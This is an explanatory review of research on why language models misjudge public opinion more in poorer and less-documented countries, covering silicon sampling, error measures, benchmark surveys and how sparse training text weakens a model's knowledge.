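# Why language models misjudge public opinion more in some countries than in others

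## How a model is asked what a country thinks, and how its error is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about public opinion, such as what share of Argentines would give up income to slow climate change or how much Poles trust their parliament. An *opinion estimate* is a model's figure for the share of a population that holds a view, or for the population's average answer on a scale. These estimates are attractive mostly because they cost less than surveys. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, notes that cross-national surveys are becoming more expensive and that a shrinking share of people respond to them.

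The estimates are less accurate for some countries than for others. In some studies, the errors are larger for poorer and less connected countries. In others, this pattern is weak or changes with the scoring method. Researchers disagree about the cause and about how much of the pattern is real.

### What a model learns from, and where text is thin

Developers train a language model to predict text by feeding it a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is likely after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, while the reverse is true after "Can you eat". A model's answers about Ghanaians' views of their courts come from the same process, applied to news stories, poll reports, forum arguments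 and anything else people wrote about Ghana, so the model has less to learn from where people wrote little.

The amount of training text from each region is hard to measure, but rough figures show that it is very uneven. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose free archive of web pages is often used to train language models, sorts its pages by the ending of the web address. In its 2026 crawls, African country endings account for 0.61 percent of pages, Asian ones for 8.89 percent and European ones for 29.70 percent. About 45 percent of pages have addresses ending in .com or .net, which aren't tied to any country. A Nigerian newspaper may publish under .com, for example, so the African figure is not a reliable measure of Africa's true share.

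Part of the reason is that people who are offline do not write web pages. According to ITU (2026), the UN telecommunications agency, 93 percent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32 percent in low-income ones. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) gives regional figures of 36 percent for Africa and between 88 and 93 percent for Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States (Russia and several of its neighbors).

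Counting websites by language does not show how many come from each country either. English is the language of 49.5 percent of websites, followed by Spanish at 6.0 percent, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). But an English page may come from Britain or Nigeria. Country information is also limited in *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalog of datasets built by language researchers. Only 18.2 percent of its core entries specify which country they represent, and 39 of 197 countries appear in none of those entries.

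### Two ways to get an estimate

The shorter method is to ask the model directly, with a prompt that names the country, gives the survey question and asks for a number. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, did this for 125 countries, ending their prompt with an instruction to reply with a single number between 0 and 100. Some of their prompts gave only the country's name and the question. Others added national statistics, such as average age and income per person, and a closely related survey result. Asking directly therefore covers anything from recall to working out a figure from facts in the prompt. A variant asks for the percentages for all the answer options at once, which gives the spread of opinion as well as the average.

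The longer method, which Argyle and colleagues named *silicon sampling*, builds a sample. The researcher takes a real person from an existing survey and describes that person's age, sex, race, income and politics in a few first-person sentences, called a "backstory". The prompt gives the backstory and then the survey question, and the model continues the text with an answer. A model that answers as a described person is a *simulated respondent*. The researcher repeats this for hundreds or thousands of people and averages the answers.

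Argyle and colleagues went to this trouble because internet users do not match the population of any country. If V is a view and B a backstory, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

By default, a model takes P(B), the mix of people, from whoever happens to write online. Silicon sampling takes the mix from a representative survey instead and uses the model only for P(V | B), how people of a given description tend to answer. This corrects only the mix, so including the right number of Nigerien farmers will not help if the model has learned little about how they answer. Argyle and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and only on surveys from the United States, whose population is among the best documented in the world.

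Wang applied this method to 30 European countries, with 685 respondents per country and backstories built from 20 survey variables, including country. Each simulated respondent answered 42 questions, and Wang compared the average for each country with the real one. Wang used two small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B.

The two methods can give very different results from the same model. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared them using GPT-4o on 100 questions from American surveys. They scored each method by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between two sets of proportions and ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Averaging simulated respondents gave a distance of 0.46, while asking directly for the distribution gave 0.22. Asking directly remained more accurate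 when the researchers matched the simulated people to the actual survey respondents.

Jang and colleagues' explanation is that chat models do not pick their answers at random. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78 percent of calls. Similarly, if 60 percent of people who fit some description would say yes to a question, a model that always gives the most likely answer will answer yes for all of them, even if it could have stated the 60 percent correctly when asked. Averaging over more simulated respondents with the same description does not correct this. A study built on simulated respondents therefore measures the combined effect of the model's knowledge of a country and this sampling fault. They tested only American opinion, so how the fault varies from country to country is still an open question.

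### Whose opinions a model resembles

Older studies gave a model survey questions without naming a country, then compared its answers with those of real people in many countries. The model's *default alignment* is how closely its answers resemble theirs. Readers often confuse these results with those from studies of estimation.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of one model from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, with those of people in different countries, using 2,556 questions from two international survey programs. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of its training text was in English, and most of the human feedback used in its later training came from North Americans.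 Asking the questions in Russian did not bring its answers closer to Russian opinion. Asking how a Russian would answer brought them closer overall, but the model sometimes caricatured Russian views. For example, when asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9 percent, although only about 31 percent of Russians choose that answer.

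Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to 107 countries and territories and five OpenAI models in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, whose 2024 version includes GPT-4o. They used ten survey questions that place each country on a map of values with two axes, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression, and measured each model's distance from each country. With no country in the prompt, GPT-4o was very close to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and farthest from Jordan (4.10). When they told the model to answer as an average person born and living in the country, the distance fell to 0.36 for Jordan but rose to 2.43 for Finland.

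That reversal is the best reason to distinguish default alignment from estimation. A model can estimate Finnish opinion poorly even when its own answers are close to those of Finns, and estimate Jordanian opinion well even when its own answers are far from those of Jordanians. Naming the country did help overall, reducing GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and lowering the distance for 71 percent of countries.

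Later models show the same default pattern. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested a set that included GPT-5 and found the models closest to countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile, and far from Egypt and Myanmar. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was not especially close to China.

### The surveys that supply the right answer

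Researchers score an estimate by comparing it with a *benchmark survey*, a survey of real people whose result is treated as the truth. Four such surveys are used often.

- The Gallup World Poll has run since 2005 in more than 160 countries, and Gallup puts over 100 of the same questions to people in all of them.
- The World Values Survey has asked about politics, religion and morals in seven waves since 1981; the latest covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each.
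- The European Social Survey draws random samples across Europe, in 30 countries in its eleventh round, and asks about trust, well-being, immigration and the like.
- Afrobarometer interviews people in African countries about democracy, government and living conditions.

Survey results are not exact. A simple random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way when opinion divides evenly, so a model's estimate that differs from the survey result by two points may still be correct.

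### Three measures of error

Write m for the model's estimate in a country, s for the survey result, and n for the number of countries. The *signed error* in one country is

signed error = m − s.

A positive value means the model guessed too high. In the Russian example above it is roughly +43 points. *Mean absolute error* drops the sign and averages over countries:

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |m − s|.

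*Between-country correlation* ignores the level altogether and asks whether the estimates rise and fall from country to country as the survey results do. With M and S for the averages of m and s over all the countries,

r = Σ (m − M)(s − S) / √[ Σ (m − M)² × Σ (s − S)² ].

It runs from −1, a perfectly reversed pattern, to 1, where the order is right and the gaps between countries keep their proportions.

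Suppose that true support for some policy is 60, 70 and 80 percent in three countries, and two models estimate it.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 60 | 70 | 80 | | | |
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 70 | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 6.7 | none |

Model B has the lower mean absolute error, and its mean signed error is zero because its 10-point overestimate in Country 1 cancels its 10-point underestimate in Country 3. But B gives every country the same estimate, so it can't show where support is higher, and its correlation is undefined because the formula would divide by zero. Model A is 10 points too low everywhere, but its estimates have exactly the right order and spacing, so its correlation is 1. A would be more useful for deciding where to run a campaign first. B would be better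 on average for someone who needs the level of support in a single country and has no survey to correct A's offset. Correlation can be perfect even when the errors are much larger than A's. Estimates of 10, 11 and 12 percent would also have a correlation of 1, but they would be off by 59 points on average.

The choice of measure also affects which *countries* seem hard to judge. Model A misses by the same amount in all three countries. Model B is an extreme case of compression, a model's tendency to make countries look more alike than they do in surveys. It is exactly right in Country 2 and off by 10 points in the others, though it contains no more information about Country 2. In real data, several Western European countries moved into the worse-estimated group when Wang scored European countries by absolute error instead of correlation.

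A model's error can also be compared with that of a simple guess. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets of human answers, including Afrobarometer and the European Social Survey, and rates 45 models against a guess that spreads the answers evenly over all the options. A score of 0 is no better than that guess, and 100 is a perfect match. Of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, the best was Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 40.80, and ten scored below zero.

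### What stands in for a count of text

The *information environment* of a country is the text that exists about it: how much there is, what language it is in, who wrote it and how reliable it is. Researchers would like to compare a model's error in each country directly with this environment, but they mostly cannot. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed little about its training data since GPT-3. Common Crawl's archive is open, but more than half of its pages have addresses with endings such as .com, .net and .org, which don't identify a continent.

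So researchers use an *information proxy*, a national figure that is expected to rise and fall with the amount of text. Powdthavee and Geiger use two, the share of people on the internet and income per person, and call them "structural indicators of information availability". Neither measures text directly, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides the amount of text online.

There are three competing explanations for why the error is larger in some countries than in others. The first, scarcity, is that too little text exists about some places for a model to learn what people there think. The second, skew, is that the error depends on who wrote the text and how faithfully it reflects local opinion, so a model can misjudge a country even when there is plenty of text about it. The third attributes much of the pattern to the choice of error measure and the way models guess,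 which can make some countries look harder to judge even when the model has learned as much about them as about others.

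## The case that models err most where least is written: evidence from opinion surveys

One explanation for the errors is that models have too little training text about some countries. Most of the text comes from rich, well-connected countries, so it includes many accounts of how Americans or Swedes feel about their lives and governments but few of how Ethiopians do. A model asked about Ethiopia has to extend patterns from elsewhere, and its estimate will be wrong to the extent that Ethiopians differ from the people who wrote most of the text. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, using survey answers from 64,000 people, and write that the errors reflect "biases rooted in global digital and economic inequality".

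If models misjudge some countries because less is written there, their error should be lower for countries with more text. Researchers have tested this by comparing error with proxies for the amount of text, or simply with whether a country is rich or Western.

### Comparisons of a few countries

Qu and Wang (2024) made one of the early comparisons in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to predict whether World Values Survey respondents from the United States, Sweden, Singapore, Brazil, Japan and South Africa would put the environment or economic growth first. They described each respondent to the model by traits such as age, sex, education and social class.

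Qu and Wang scored the answers with Cohen's kappa, which measures how often the model picked the same answer as the real person, corrected for matches expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.239 for the United States, 0.024 for Japan and 0.006 for South Africa. Agreement was modest even for the United States, and for South Africa it was barely better than chance. Kappa compares answers person by person, so a low value doesn't show that the model got the national share wrong.

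Qu and Wang concluded that models do better in Western, English-speaking and developed nations. Their figures support "Western" much better than the other two labels. Across the six countries, kappa had a correlation of 0.97 with being Western, 0.56 with being developed and 0.10 with having English as the main language. A scarcity of written material doesn't easily explain why GPT-3.5 did hardly better in Japan than in South Africa, because Japan is rich, nearly everyone there is online, and Qu and Wang put the question to the model in Japanese. But with only six countries and one question, a single odd result can change all three correlations a lot.

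*Beyond WEIRD* (the acronym stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) compares GPT-4's simulated respondents with real people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The simulated answers were reasonably close to the real ones in all three countries, but across the full set of questions they tended to correlate less strongly with the real answers in the two Gulf states. GPT-4 also portrayed people as more progressive and more financially literate than they are, but less so in the Gulf states. Where GPT-4 was most accurate therefore depends on the measure. Both Gulf states are rich and almost entirely online, so neither income nor internet use would have predicted the weaker correlation.

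Powdthavee and Geiger also cite *Predicting Climate Policy Support with Large Language Models* (Xia and colleagues, 2025), in which models predicted support for climate policies better in countries with a high Human Development Index. The index is a United Nations score that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute this result to richer training data on those countries, which make opinion there easier to predict.

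### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

With only a handful of countries, researchers can't separate the effects of wealth from those of culture or the quirks of one question. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used 64 countries, drawing 1,000 respondents at random from each in the latest wave of the World Values Survey (2017 to 2022). They asked language models to estimate each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, given the person's country and a profile of 46 items built from their other answers, including income, health, religion, trust in the police and how much freedom they feel. They tested two mid-sized models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and two small ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024 and early 2025.

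This is close to a silicon sample, except that the model predicts a person's answer instead of answering as that person. Mean absolute error also has a different meaning here, because it is averaged over people instead of countries. Two Kenyans with identical profiles may rate their lives at 4 and 8, and no method that works from the profile can be right about both, so even a model with perfect knowledge of Kenya would make some errors.

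To see how much error is avoidable, the researchers fitted an ordinary regression, which finds the weight for each trait that best reproduces the survey's answers. They fitted it on 80 percent of the respondents and tested it on the rest, where it was off by 1.37 points on average. GPT and Llama were off by 1.57 points and Gemma by 1.80, with Claude in between. Gemma's error was 0.43 points, or about 31 percent, larger than the regression's, a gap comparable to the effect of unemployment or marriage on life satisfaction. The regression had a big advantage because it learned from about 51,000 real answers, while the language models had none. These results suggest that the models learned from general text most, but not all, of what the profile can reveal about a person's satisfaction.

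Every method, including the regression, did worst on people who rate their lives at 4 or below and best on those who rate them from 6 to 8. This matters for comparing countries because dissatisfied people are more common in some countries than in others.

### Splitting the error into people and places

A raw average of the errors in each country would mix up two possibilities. A model may be bad at judging Ethiopia, or it may be bad at judging poor and unhealthy people anywhere, who are more numerous in Ethiopia than in the Netherlands. The study's preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), gives the clearest account of how the researchers tried to separate the two.

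1. For each person, take the absolute error.
2. Fit a regression that accounts for this error by the person's traits and country:

   |m − s| = b·x + a + u

Here m is the model's guess, s is the survey answer, x is the person's traits, b is the weight on each trait, a is a separate number for each country, and u is whatever is left over. The *trait part* is the average of b·x over the people in each country, which is the error one would expect from the kinds of people who live there. The *country part* is a, the extra error in that country after allowing for its mix of people. Each part is then compared with the country's Human Development Index, income per person, internet use and income inequality.

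An example with invented numbers shows how the error splits into a trait part and a country part. Suppose a model is off by 1.4 points for healthy people and 2.2 points for unhealthy people, wherever they live. The trait part is then 1.48 points in a country where 10 percent of people are unhealthy, and 1.72 points in one where 40 percent are. If the real average error in the second country is 1.9 points, the country part is the remaining 0.18 points.

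For all four models, the trait part was smaller in countries with higher development, income and internet use, and larger in more unequal ones, as the scarcity view predicts. Pataranutaporn and colleagues take this to mean that the models have a better grasp of how income, health and other traits relate to satisfaction in rich countries. The regression supports only the weaker conclusion that the models are worse at judging the kinds of people who are common in poor countries. It uses one set of weights for all 64 countries, so the trait part can differ between two countries only because their people differ. In the invented example, the model judges healthy people equally well in both countries, and unhealthy people equally badly, but the trait part is still larger in the less healthy country. These errors are a real problem for anyone who wants to use the models in poor countries, but they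 aren't evidence that the models lack knowledge of the countries themselves.

In countries with below-median development, satisfaction rises more steeply with income than it does in richer countries, presumably because extra income makes more difference where people have less. All four models predicted nearly the same slope in both groups, which was too shallow for the poorer countries and too steep for the richer ones. The researchers see the influence of text from wealthy places in this result. But if the models had simply copied the pattern of rich countries, their predictions for those countries would have been right. They seem instead to have applied a single compromise slope everywhere.

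The part of the error associated with country is the better test of the view that models err most where least is written. For GPT, Gemma and Llama, it was related to development, income and internet use in the direction expected under that view, but for Claude it had little relation to any of them.

The journal article is not entirely clear about what this result measures. According to its main text, the country effects come from the models' predicted *satisfaction* and become more negative in less developed countries. According to the caption of the matching chart, they come from the prediction *error*, as in the preprint, where they grow larger in less developed countries. Only the error version bears on the scarcity of written material, because a model that predicts lower satisfaction in poorer countries may be correct.

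The next table uses the version with the error. The average guesses are from the preprint, where the average survey answer is 7.01.

| Model | Average guess | Is the country part larger in less developed countries? | Where the country part is smallest and largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.93 | Yes | Netherlands, Ethiopia |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.95 | Yes | Netherlands, Ethiopia |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.00 | Yes | Iraq, Mexico |
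| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.34 | Little relation | Malaysia, Ethiopia |

Claude was the exception because its error didn't generally rise from richer to poorer countries, though Ethiopia was its worst country too. Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown of Claude's training text by country, but that text is probably not much less tilted toward rich countries than the other three models' training text. If so, scarce text doesn't lead to larger error in every model, and something about how a model was built or how it produces its estimates must also matter.

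Gemma was most accurate for Iraq, where people are among the least satisfied in the survey, and least accurate for Mexico, where they are among the most satisfied. It seems unlikely that Google, Gemma's developer, had more text about Iraq than about Mexico. A simpler explanation is that Gemma's guesses were about a point too low on average. A model that guesses low for every country will be close to the truth in an unhappy country and far from it in a happy one. Conversely, the other models' guesses averaged about 7 or a little more, so they would miss badly in Ethiopia, even with plenty of text about it, if they kept guessing near 7.

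The published comparisons of error with development cover only the language models. The same comparison for the ordinary regression would help. That regression was fitted to real answers from all 64 countries, so scarce text could not have increased its error. If its error were also larger in poor countries, part of the slope for the language models would not be due to training text.

### How much the models flatten the differences between countries

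Satisfaction itself also differs between countries after allowing for people's traits. In the survey, countries range from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. In the models' guesses, these differences mostly fell between −0.5 and +0.5 points, and Llama's stayed within 0.2 points of zero. Every profile given to the models named the country, but this changed their guesses very little.

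The models greatly compressed the differences between countries at both ends of the range. Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe have the lowest country effects in the survey, but the models put them only slightly below average. Mexico, Colombia and Peru have much higher satisfaction than the United States in the survey, but the models gave them effects near or below zero.

Ethiopia and Zimbabwe fit the scarcity account well. With little text about how people there see their lives, a model has no basis for guessing anything other than the usual figure. When the researchers told Claude that satisfaction tends to be lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its error there fell substantially, as one would expect if a missing fact had caused part of it. Latin America fits less well. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call the region's "happiness advantage" well documented, and economists have written about it for more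 than twenty years. This information had been published in English, but the models' guesses didn't reflect it. Scarcity could still be part of the explanation if a few academic papers have too little influence among billions of pages, but then the total amount written about Mexico would no longer be the relevant measure.

### One climate question in 125 countries

Powdthavee and Geiger's study of climate opinion, posted as a preprint in January 2026, covers the most countries and compares error with the proxies most directly. Its benchmark is a set of questions in the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022, with nearly 130,000 respondents in 125 countries. Interviewers asked people whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and then how many others in their country they thought would do so.

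The models had to estimate the average answer to the second question, which measures what people believe about others' opinions. These beliefs are usually too pessimistic. Worldwide, 69 percent of people say they would contribute, but people guess that only 43 percent would. The fullest prompt gave the model the country's name, figures on age, education, religion, income, inequality and temperature, and the share of people who said they would contribute (62.2 percent in Argentina, for example). The model therefore had the real level of support and had to estimate how far people underestimate it.

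With all this information, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by about 5 percentage points on average, Llama 4 Maverick by about 7, GPT-4o mini by about 13, and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 15.

Powdthavee and Geiger expected the models to do better in countries with more resources and better connections. For each of the four models, they fitted a straight line between its error in each country and the share of people there who use the internet, and another between its error and income per person. All four models tended to make smaller errors where internet use or income was higher, and Powdthavee and Geiger calculated that a relation this clear would arise by luck less than one time in a thousand in each case. They attribute it to "representation bias in global training data".

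The strength of the relation is moderate. R-squared, the share of the variation in error between countries that a fitted line accounts for, ranged from 0.08 to 0.24 for internet use and from 0.11 to 0.27 for income, which correspond to correlations of roughly −0.3 to −0.5. This is respectable for a social science result with a single crude predictor. But internet use leaves at least three quarters of the variation in error unexplained, so a country's level of internet use gives only a rough idea of how far to trust the estimate for it. Gemini, which had the largest errors overall, also had the steepest relation with both proxies. There were visible exceptions to the pattern. For example, Llama's errors were lowest in both Europe and Africa.

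Each regression used one proxy and no other variables. Richer countries also have more people online, so the results for income and internet use are largely the same finding. The regressions also cannot rule out that some other feature of rich countries, such as the content of their opinions or the quality of their surveys, explains the results.

The recurring pattern supports the scarcity explanation more strongly than any one of these regressions does. It appeared with GPT-3.5 on a question about economic growth, with four newer models on life satisfaction, and again on climate beliefs in twice as many countries. The scoring methods differed, and some results were compared with the World Values Survey and others with the Gallup World Poll, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one questionnaire. However, the two largest studies share an author, Powdthavee, and two models, GPT-4o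 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they are less independent than they look. None of the models is current, and Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku in February 2026.

### What changed when the climate study was published

PNAS Nexus published a much more cautious version of the climate study at the end of October 2026. The preprint's title said that models "accurately predict" these beliefs. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) turns that claim into a question and mostly answers no. The main text no longer includes the regressions on internet use and income, though the description of methods still mentions the ones on internet use. Powdthavee and Geiger don't say that the relation was wrong, but they no longer present it as a main finding.

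One reason for caution is that even the best model, Claude, captured little of the difference between countries. Its error was 5.06 points, only slightly below the 5.44 points that would result from answering the survey's average, 41.31 percent, for every country. When Powdthavee and Geiger left the share of willing people out of the prompt, the estimates had almost no correlation with the survey.

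The preprint had reported a correlation of 0.77 for Claude, which sounds like detailed knowledge of countries. But that figure compared *perception gaps*, the share of people willing to pay minus the share that people believe would pay. To get the model's gap, the authors subtracted its estimate from the real share of willing people, so the same survey figure went into both sides of the comparison. That figure also varies more between countries than the beliefs do, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 12.5 points against 7.4. The standard deviation of the real gaps is 8.65 points. For a model that gives the same answer for every country, the correlation would then be

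(12.5² + 8.65² − 7.4²) / (2 × 12.5 × 8.65) ≈ 0.82,

which is higher than Claude's. The published version compares the estimated beliefs with the real beliefs directly, and Claude's correlation drops to 0.51.

Claude's estimates varied only about half as much between countries as the survey's figures did. When a model's guesses stay that close to the average, its error in a country depends largely on how unusual the country is. Error could then rise as income falls simply because beliefs in poorer countries lie further from the world average, even if missing text played no part. GPT's and Gemini's guesses varied more than the real figures and were far too high on average. Their errors more likely come from giving the share of people willing to pay much more weight than the survey supports. In Guinea, for example, about 84 percent of people say they would pay, but they believe that only about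 40 percent of others would, so a model that relies too heavily on the first number will badly overestimate the second.

Powdthavee and Geiger now say that limited data and systematic misrepresentation could both contribute to the larger errors in poorer, non-Western countries, and that their design can't separate the two.

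## How scarce text about a country becomes weak knowledge of it

When people write little about a country, a language model's training text rarely mentions it. The model sees few sentences that connect the country with any particular fact, so it stores the connection weakly. When someone asks about that fact, more common patterns can outweigh the weak connection, and the model then gives an answer that would suit a better-documented country or the world as a whole.

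Researchers have tested each of these steps, but almost always with facts instead of opinions. Much of the work uses small open models, because their training text is public and searchable.

### Counting how often text mentions a country

*Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) gave ten language models sentence openings such as "I live in" and recorded the probability of each of 127 country names coming next. It compared these probabilities with each country's share of English speakers, because the models had learned from English text. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Relative to the number of English speakers, Canada's probability was about 36 times Pakistan's.

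A country counts as erased if its share of English speakers is more than three times the probability that the model gives it. With p for the share of speakers and q for the model's probability, a model's score is

erasure = Σ p × log(p / q), summed over the erased countries.

The score is zero if no country meets the threshold, and it rises most when a model underrepresents a country with many speakers. Most of the 127 countries were never erased, but Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda were underrepresented in all ten models.

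To look for the cause, Schwöbel's team counted country names in the Pile, a public collection of text used to train one of the models, GPT-NeoX. Measured against population, erasure was 0.46 for both the model and the Pile. Measured against the Pile's mention counts, the model's erasure was only 0.08, so GPT-NeoX had reproduced the proportions of its training text almost exactly. Schwöbel and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, but it's hard to think of another cause that would produce such a close match.

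A model can learn to name a country without learning more about it, though. A little extra training on sentences like "I live in" removed most of GPT-2's erasure, but it can't have taught the model anything new about Pakistan.

Counts for newer training text are just as uneven. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training text for OLMo-2, a family of fully open models, mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Luxembourg gets roughly ten mentions per resident, against one for every three people in China. But a model learns from the total, so a small country can have many mentions per person and still leave the model little to learn from. Image captions are similarly skewed. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) reports that the English captions used to train image models over-represent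 the United States, Britain and Canada and under-represent African and South American countries. In the Japanese captions, Japan is the most common country.

### From mentions to stored facts

A model learns very little about a country from text that only mentions its name. To learn that Paris is the capital of France, it needs text in which the two appear together. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counts how often such pairs occur in the same stretch of training text, for 25 kinds of fact.

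They then looked at how models store these facts. A model represents "France" as a long list of numbers. For some kinds of fact, one simple formula turns the numbers for any country into the numbers for its capital or its currency. If the researchers can use the formula to edit the numbers for France so that the model names a different country's capital, the model really uses what the formula captures. The success rate of these edits correlated more strongly with how often the two items in a pair, such as France and Paris, appeared together in the training text (0.82) than with how often the first item appeared at all (0.66). The edits almost always worked once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, about 2,000 times for GPT-J and about 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B.

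If opinions work the same way, a model's knowledge of Nigerian opinion should depend on how much text connects Nigerians with the subject of the question, such as trust in the courts, rather than on how often text mentions Nigeria. That may be a tiny part of all the text that mentions the country. However, *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns or forgets, and that its model was more accurate on facts whose subject and object the text had named explicitly.

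Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer an account of why rare facts are weak. A model has to store more facts than it has separate room for, so they overlap and interfere with one another. Repetition makes a fact's signal stronger, and a larger model has less interference. To test this, they asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked automatically whether the references were real, correct and relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the best-fitting curve was

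quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19.

Here P is the model's size in billions of parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for the amount of training text. Together they account for 60 percent of the variation in quality. The two weights imply that making a model about twice as large offsets having a tenth as much written about a topic. Smith's team studied only references and did not test whether other kinds of knowledge follow the same curve.

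### What a model answers when it has stored little

Chan's team has the best evidence on the last step because they changed the training text. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about fifteen times larger, but France appears three times as often in OLMo-2's training text. Early in training, the models tended to pick the country they had seen more often. Later they tended to choose based on the countries' order in the question, and only after that, if at all, based on size.

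The researchers then trained small models on text in which every country appeared about equally often. The habit of picking the familiar name became much weaker, and the models learned to compare the countries correctly sooner. So the uneven text was a cause of the habit. The same order of stages appeared in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, though not every stage appeared in every task. The small models never quite lost the habit. Late in training, they were still more accurate when the right answer was also the more familiar country.

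Picking the familiar name often gives the right answer, because larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales).

These guesses are also hard to spot. In the references study, Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. The references were correctly formatted, but many did not exist. Similarly, a model told to give a number between 0 and 100 will give one whether or not it has anything to base it on. Counting a model's answers therefore doesn't show whether they are right. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) asked Llama 3 8B for AI statistics on 213 countries and territories and classed any numerical reply as factual. Angola, Laos and Madagascar were among the 20 places with the highest "knowledge rates", which may only mean that the model was more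 likely to make up numbers for them.

### Larger models know more but remain uneven

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, tested whether making a model larger is enough to even out its knowledge of different parts of the world. They asked models of many sizes "Where is X in the world?" about 39,504 places. They then fitted a regression that predicts each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal numbers, rather than scoring its answers, and tested the regression on places they had held back.

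Larger models made smaller location errors on every continent. For Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, errors were smaller in countries that the Pile mentions more, but the relation was mild, and in the smallest model it could have been chance. Godey and colleagues also calculated the Gini coefficient of the errors, a measure of inequality that is zero when every country has the same error, and found that larger models' errors were spread more unevenly across countries.

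The curve from the references study shows how error can fall everywhere and still become more unequal. For two model sizes and two amounts of text, the curve gives the following quality scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model size | Topic with 1,000,000 works | Topic with 100 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.40 |

The small model does poorly on both topics, falling short of a perfect score by 0.75 on the popular one and by 0.95, only slightly more, on the obscure one. The large model does better on both, falling short by 0.19 and 0.60, but its error on the obscure topic is about three times its error on the popular one.

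Godey's models date from 2023 or earlier, and most were tiny by current standards. More recent results suggest that as models improve, the unevenness becomes limited to increasingly rare topics. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the references study, quality had almost no overall relation to the amount written about a topic, because the model got nearly everything right. But it scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works.

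### How well models fit what people write

In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) measured how well two families of models, OPT and BLOOM, could predict the words in English tweets posted near 927 airports in 130 countries. To keep the subject matter similar, they built each sample from one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "money" and "family".

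The measure is perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words people wrote. On a scale where 0 is the average and lower is better, the largest OPT model scored −1.17 for the United States and −0.84 for Britain, but 1.06 for India and 1.38 for Malaysia. The OPT and BLOOM families had different training text, but apart from the smallest BLOOM model, they predicted text from much the same places well or poorly.

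A country's population, income per person and international air traffic all failed to predict how well the models fitted its tweets. Dunn and colleagues suspect that the differences in fit depend on where the training text comes from, but they could not check this. A later paper, *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), audits six widely used training collections as part of a study of bias toward American English.

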